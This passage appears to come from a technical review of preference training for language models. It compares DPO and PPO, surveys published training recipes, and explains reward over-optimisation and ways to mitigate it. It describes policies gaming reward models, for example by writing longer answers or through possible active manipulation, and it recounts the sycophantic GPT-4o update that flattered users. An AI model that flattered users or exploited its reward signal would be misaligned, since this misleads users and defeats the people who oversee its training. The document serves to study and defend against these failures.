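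*LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, reports that Meta tried PPO for Llama 3 but found that DPO needed less computing for its large models and performed better. In a 2025 experiment by Malik and colleagues, most of the PPO policies performed about as well as the DPO version.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) scored several methods on small models in eight categories, such as mathematics and writing. These are the averages for two models with 3 billion parameters.

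| Method | SmolLM-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 4.84 | 6.33 |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 |
| PPO | 4.94 | 6.23 |
| GRPO | 4.69 | 6.36 |
| KTO | 4.70 | 6.31 |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 2.12 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on one model and lower on the other, by less than a quarter of a point each time. On SmolLM-3B, every method except PPO left the model slightly worse than before. Differences this small could come from chance or from settings, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines supervised fine-tuning with a penalty on the rejected response and uses no reference model. It collapsed on one model but not the other.

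PPO tends to beat DPO by about a point when researchers tune PPO well and give both methods the same labels. The evidence for this small advantage is good, but it comes mostly from models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Developers can easily lose a point through a poor learning rate or gain several by choosing better comparisons, so many prefer DPO because they can run more experiments with it. For example, Ivison and colleagues, several of whom worked at the Allen Institute for AI, recommended PPO in June 2024, but five months later the institute's *Tulu 3* chose DPO for its simplicity and speed.

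### What published recipes do with preference data

Six technical reports from 2024 to 2026 describe the stages of training in order. They are the reports on OLMo, Llama 3 and Tülu 3, along with *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), *Olmo 3* (2025) and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). In the table, "checkable rewards" means reinforcement learning in which a program verifies the answer.

| Model | Report | Order of stages | Use of preference data |
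|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | February 2024 | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO | Three passes over the data, with β at 0.1 |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, in rounds | Reward model selects responses for fine-tuning; DPO uses the newest comparisons, with β at 0.1 |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, checkable rewards | Length-normalised DPO on 271,409 pairs (8B) or 334,302 pairs (70B), mostly labelled by GPT-4o |
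| OLMo 2 | January 2025 | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, checkable rewards | Model-labelled pairs, some with responses from the model in training |
| Olmo 3 | December 2025 | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, checkable rewards | Pairs that contrast a strong model's response with a weak one's, and model-labelled pairs |
| Instella-MoE | September 2026 | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO | A public dataset made for Olmo 3 |

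All six models use DPO after supervised fine-tuning, but these choices are not all independent, because the Allen Institute produced four of the models and Instella-MoE reuses the institute's data. Lambert lists NVIDIA's Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant, while NVIDIA's Llama3-Nemotron-70B-Instruct used RLOO with a reward model.

The recipes differ most in how they build the pairs. For Tülu 3, several models answered each prompt and GPT-4o rated the answers. Including responses from the model being trained improved the results. Adding new prompts also helped, but making six times as many pairs from the same prompts did not.

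Olmo 3 uses delta learning, the idea that the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than the quality of either. In its reasoning data, the preferred response comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. The larger model's response is assumed to be better, so nobody has to judge the pair. Olmo 3 treats preference training as a way to improve reasoning beyond what supervised fine-tuning can do, as well as to match people's preferences.

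Later work has found limits to delta learning. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) used Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B to write new responses for the preference data of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and training on the new pairs gave worse results than training on the originals. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed with users for the sake of agreeing. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after the later reinforcement learning. Training only on delta pairs raised it more than training only on pairs judged by GPT-4.1.

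The first DPO run made Instella-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, less accurate than it had been after supervised fine-tuning, although the same recipe had not harmed a conventional model. The developers suspected the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the experts, which they had set up for much higher learning rates. When they switched these mechanisms off during DPO, the model became more helpful and kept its reasoning ability.

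These recipes come from developers who publish their methods. Companies that sell access to closed models disclose much less, and Lambert describes the most advanced research as often hidden inside large technology companies. It can be hard to find out even which algorithm they use. For example, Xu and colleagues state that PPO produced both ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI said that it trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning, but for Claude, Xu and colleagues cite only the address of its chat website.

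Lambert expects more developers to return to reinforcement learning for preference data, because the large investment in it for reasoning models will already have given them the software and expertise.

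## When higher reward stops meaning better answers

PPO, best-of-n and DPO all move a language model towards responses that score well by a standard learned from comparisons. At first, the answers improve as the score rises. With enough optimisation, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

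### Why optimisation finds a reward model's mistakes

A reward model learns from comparisons between responses that earlier policies wrote. During optimisation it scores responses from a policy that keeps changing, and its accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't show how well it will score these new responses. Suppose it greatly overrates one kind of response that the earlier policies wrote once in 100,000 attempts. A test on 10,000 comparisons will probably miss the mistake. But if the policy writes such a response during training, the large reward makes it more likely to write another.

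Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, distinguish several ways in which this can happen. The mildest involves only random error. Suppose a score is the response's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions. If V is the variance of quality and W the variance of the error, then

expected gain in quality = gain in score × V / (V + W)

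If quality and random error have equal variances, a response that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better than average, and the other point is random error. Quality still rises with the score in this model, but more slowly, so random error alone can't explain why answers get worse.

Quality falls only if the reward model misjudges unfamiliar text. Suppose the responses in its training data run from 20 to 200 words and the longer ones are always better. The reward model learns to favour length, and the policy learns to write 1,000 words, a length no labeller judged. Gao and colleagues expect such failures to explain most of the decline they measured. They also describe a case in which the policy actively manipulates the reward model. They thought their own models too weak to do this and warned against extrapolating their results to models capable of it.

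### A reward model in place of people

Tracking true quality throughout optimisation would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as the winner. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

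They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and recorded both the proxy's score and the gold score. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

The proxy scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell. The table shows the answers best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy with 12 million parameters.

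| Responses drawn | Chosen answer, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold scores for a single prompt are noisy, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts. The gold reward model defines quality in this experiment, but it also makes mistakes. It scored the pothole above the sponge, the riddle's usual answer.

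### Where the gold score peaks

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the average gold scores well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. The gold score is then

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

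The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it is β exp(α/β − 1). One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score for best-of-n, but by the formula this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.

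The table uses invented constants, with α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.00 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 10 | Below 0 | 1.39 |
| 400 | 20 | Below 0 | 0.02 |

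With these constants, best-of-n peaks at a score of 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. At four times that divergence, its score is back to where it started. Reinforcement learning peaks at a score of 1.48, at about 55 nats.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, or about 6 nats. The formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000 responses, or about 10 nats, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

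### What moves the peak

Larger reward models have a smaller β, so the gold score peaks later and higher. Under reinforcement learning, α barely changed with the reward model's size, so all of the improvement came from β. In the invented example, cutting β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 55 nats to about 400 and doubles the highest gold score. For best-of-n, halving β would move the peak to 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion responses per prompt to reach. With a good enough reward model, a developer using best-of-n would therefore run out of computing power long before reaching the peak.

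More comparisons also helped, though α and β changed less regularly with the amount of data than with size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693 on held-out comparisons. Repeated passes over the same data helped much less than more data. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, four passes gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

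Policy size had little effect on overoptimisation across the two sizes tested. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two optimisation methods, because reinforcement learning needs much more of it to reach a given gold score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

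### The same decline with human judges

An experiment in which one reward model judges another could miss something about how people judge, but Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the decline with human judges in 2020. They trained summarisation policies with PPO against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with those written by Reddit users. The summaries improved under light optimisation and then got worse. Eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with the labellers' choices. At a KL divergence of 250 nats from the starting policy, the summaries were long, poor and full of odd quirks, although they still gave the rough gist of the post.

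The finished reward model also agreed with labellers less often on optimised text. The 6.7-billion-parameter version matched a labeller's choice 69.7% of the time on summaries from the supervised model, and 62.3% on summaries from the policy trained with human feedback. Labellers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time on the policy's summaries, because people find it harder to choose when both summaries are good. The reward model's lower agreement may therefore not be due to over-optimisation.

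### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss stops changing once the margin is wide enough. They tried each method with seven strengths of the constraint on KL divergence, and GPT-4 judged the summaries against human ones.

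For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. For loosely restrained models, it peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then fell. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a curve quadratic in KL divergence. But a curve quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the fit doesn't show that this particular formula is the right one.

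The cause in DPO differs from the one in PPO. Xu and colleagues showed, using an example with three responses, that DPO's loss can leave the probability of unjudged responses undetermined. Contradictory labels make this worse. If the reference model writes A and B equally often, and each has won one comparison against the other, any policy that gives A and B equal probability minimises the loss, even one that writes the unjudged response C 99.8% of the time.

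This study used GPT-4 in place of people, and its models were small. The results are good evidence that skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem, but weaker evidence about how soon the problem would appear in a large model with varied data.

### Longer answers

A slight bias in the labels can become a strong bias in the policy. Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. An accurate reward model will score the longer answer 0.2 points higher. With a KL penalty as weak as InstructGPT's, the optimal policy would multiply the longer answer's probability relative to the shorter one by more than 20,000, although real training runs stop well short of that.

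Stiennon and colleagues measured the bias by asking labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then checking whether their reward model scored the edited versions higher. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

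The policy then learned to write longer summaries. Length accounted for about a third of the difference in human preference between the supervised and human-feedback models with 6.7 billion parameters. After the researchers corrected for length, people still preferred the human-feedback model's summaries to those of Reddit users about 65% of the time, down roughly five points. So most of the improvement did not come from length. The task limited summaries to fewer than 48 tokens, but general assistants have no such limit, and Gao and colleagues mention very long answers to InstructGPT prompts that called for short ones.

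Rafailov and colleagues measured how closely a DPO model's changes in probability followed response length alone. The link was much stronger in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and stronger when the KL restraint was tight. They hypothesise that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to change, learns the simplest pattern in the data first. This suggests that even light optimisation may still produce length bias.

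### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. It is harder to measure than length, because a good answer can agree with a user who is right. Labels that reward agreement can also accurately record what people chose. The best-documented case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in the spring of 2025.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

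OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI said that this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

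OpenAI's automated evaluations did not reveal the problem, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive signals, and later called this the wrong decision. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, OpenAI said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

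This account comes from the company itself and includes no experiment that removes one change at a time. It suggests that thumbs-up data contributed, but doesn't show how much. The episode also differs from the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. In their experiment the proxy scores rose while the judge's scores fell, whereas the users who tested GPT-4o's update apparently did like it. The mistake was treating their approval as the goal. Gao and colleagues identified this gap between labels and what people want as a second source of over-optimisation, but their method can't detect it because the gold reward model's labels are correct by definition.

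### What the KL penalty can and can't do

The KL penalty is the standard protection against over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues tested it with PPO, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL divergence. But at any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score without changing the gold score, which widened the gap between them. They concluded that the penalty worked like stopping the run early, but cautioned that the result might depend on PPO's settings.

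The KL penalty can't guarantee that a policy won't exploit the reward model's mistakes. Suppose the reference model writes some worthless response once in a million attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1,000 points above the others. A policy that writes it 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by 10 points. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.08 nats, so at 0.02 per nat the penalty is less than 0.002. The penalty is reliable only if the reward model's mistakes are modest. If scores followed a normal distribution, the same divergence could raise the average score by at most 0.4 standard deviations.

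KL divergence also doesn't distinguish changes that matter from those that don't. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can move far from its starting point without affecting either score, while a small, targeted change can substantially alter its behaviour.

Early stopping has the same effect with less computation, but the developer has to know when to stop, and the training figures are a poor guide. Rafailov and colleagues found that neither the loss nor the share of comparisons the model ranked correctly had a strong relationship with the quality of its summaries. For models of the same size trained with IPO, they found no clear relationship. A developer therefore needs a separate judge to rate versions of the model saved during training. For DPO, their results suggest saving several versions within the first pass over the data.

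### Ensembles and averaged weights

A policy can exploit a mistake in one reward model more easily than a mistake in several at once. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random starting points. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a fixed multiple of the variance, which penalises disagreement among the models.

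In the invented example below, one of the five models badly overrates response A. The example uses a multiple of 0.5, which worked best for the researchers with best-of-n.

| | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 5.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Response B | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The average favours A, and the two cautious rules favour B.

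The researchers repeated Gao and colleagues' design with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences as the gold standard. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and by 70% to 75% with noisy ones. Over-optimisation did not occur with the two cautious rules, but it did with averaging when the labels were noisy.

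Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced it but didn't remove it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed it without noticeably hurting performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to remove over-optimisation, which greatly lowered the final gold score. An ensemble therefore lets developers use a much weaker penalty.

None of these rules helps with a mistake that all five models share, and models trained on the same labels can easily share one, such as a preference for longer answers. The clean results with best-of-n may also be partly due to the flipped labels being random, because separately trained models are most likely to disagree on random errors.

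Scoring with an ensemble takes more computation than scoring with one reward model. Developers can reduce the computation by giving one shared network several output layers, but *UMM-RM* (2025) reports that ensembles which also vary small sets of weights inside the network are harder to exploit. Another option, used in WARM, is to average the parameters of several reward models into one, so that scoring takes no more computation than with a single model. According to *UMM-RM*, parameter averaging makes scores more reliable on unfamiliar text, but the evidence that it helps during optimisation is less direct than the evidence for ensembles. Averaging also discards the disagreement between models, which the cautious rules use as a warning.

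### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

If a reward model fails on unfamiliar responses, developers can collect comparisons on the current policy's responses and retrain it. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d from successive rounds add up. If developers split a total distance d into k equal rounds, the gold score becomes

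d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

so retraining adds βd ln k. In the invented example, a single run to d = 10 has a gold score of 1.39. Two rounds would raise it to 2.78 and four to 4.17. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so the fourth round is worth less than the second, and labels for each round cost about the same. The estimate can't hold for ever, as the researchers note, since it promises unlimited gains from ever smaller rounds.

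The α term doesn't change in this calculation. Fresh comparisons help with responses the reward model has never seen, but a policy will still select for random errors in the scores. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes broadly consistent results from Wolf and others, who found that retraining on updated human feedback slowed over-optimisation, with smaller gains in each round.

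Fresh labels also have to come from people who prefer better answers. Thumbs-up data from ChatGPT users are very fresh, but OpenAI said they probably made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse.

### Correcting for length

Because length is easy to count, developers can subtract its effect from the score or add a term for it to the loss. Rafailov and colleagues tested a length correction in DPO with the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The corrected model won more comparisons once they controlled for length, but it did worse than ordinary DPO at small KL divergences. It also still over-optimised, possibly more severely than ordinary DPO. They conclude that a policy can exploit other features even when length is corrected for.

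A related approach, ODIN, changes the reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists it among methods that decompose the reward, separating the part that a policy could exploit, such as credit for length, from the part that reflects quality. Developers can then optimise only the quality part. This requires them to know which feature to separate, and sycophancy, unlike length, has no simple measure such as a word count.

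### Whether stronger reward models solve the problem

Gao and colleagues' results suggest that larger reward models and more data should delay the decline, but their largest proxy had 3 billion parameters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, return to the question with newer models and ask how much gain a given number of comparisons can support.

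Their theory treats the problem as picking the best item from a collection. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and a policy has no information about the quality of any others. If quality is normally distributed, the best of m responses lies at most about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the average. With K as the limit on KL divergence, σ as the standard deviation of quality and p as the share of responses that could answer a given prompt, the gain in quality is at most

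σ √( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. When K is small, more comparisons don't help, and when K is large, further optimisation brings no real improvement and risks over-optimisation. The useful KL divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify at most about 2.3 more nats.

In the experiment, a 70-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for human raters and labelled up to 300,000 comparisons of responses to 1,000 prompts from Arena. Aouad and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels, then used best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses to find the highest gold score each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak score,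 compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, and fitted slightly better than √(ln M) when the labels were noisy. The exact form is therefore uncertain, but the gains from adding comparisons clearly shrink rapidly.

If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%, and going from 30,000 to 300,000 by about 11%. The same curve fitted all three proxy sizes, so using a larger proxy doesn't avoid this slow growth. The study used no human judges and trained no policies, but it reproduced its best-of-n results by reweighting sampled responses to approximate the best policy under a KL penalty.

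Other recent evidence is weaker. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), which concerns image generation, classes reward models as strong or weak by how well they predict human choices. It offers the plausible hypothesis that weak ones are easier to exploit. In the Arena experiment by Frick and colleagues, however, several reward models that scored well on a benchmark produced no better policy, so benchmark accuracy alone is not enough.

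Larger reward models also take more compute to pretrain and run. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles of small reward models and larger single reward models improved the gold score in separate ways. When they used proxies of 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as large as their policy, the cautious ensembles still did noticeably better than a single proxy of that size.
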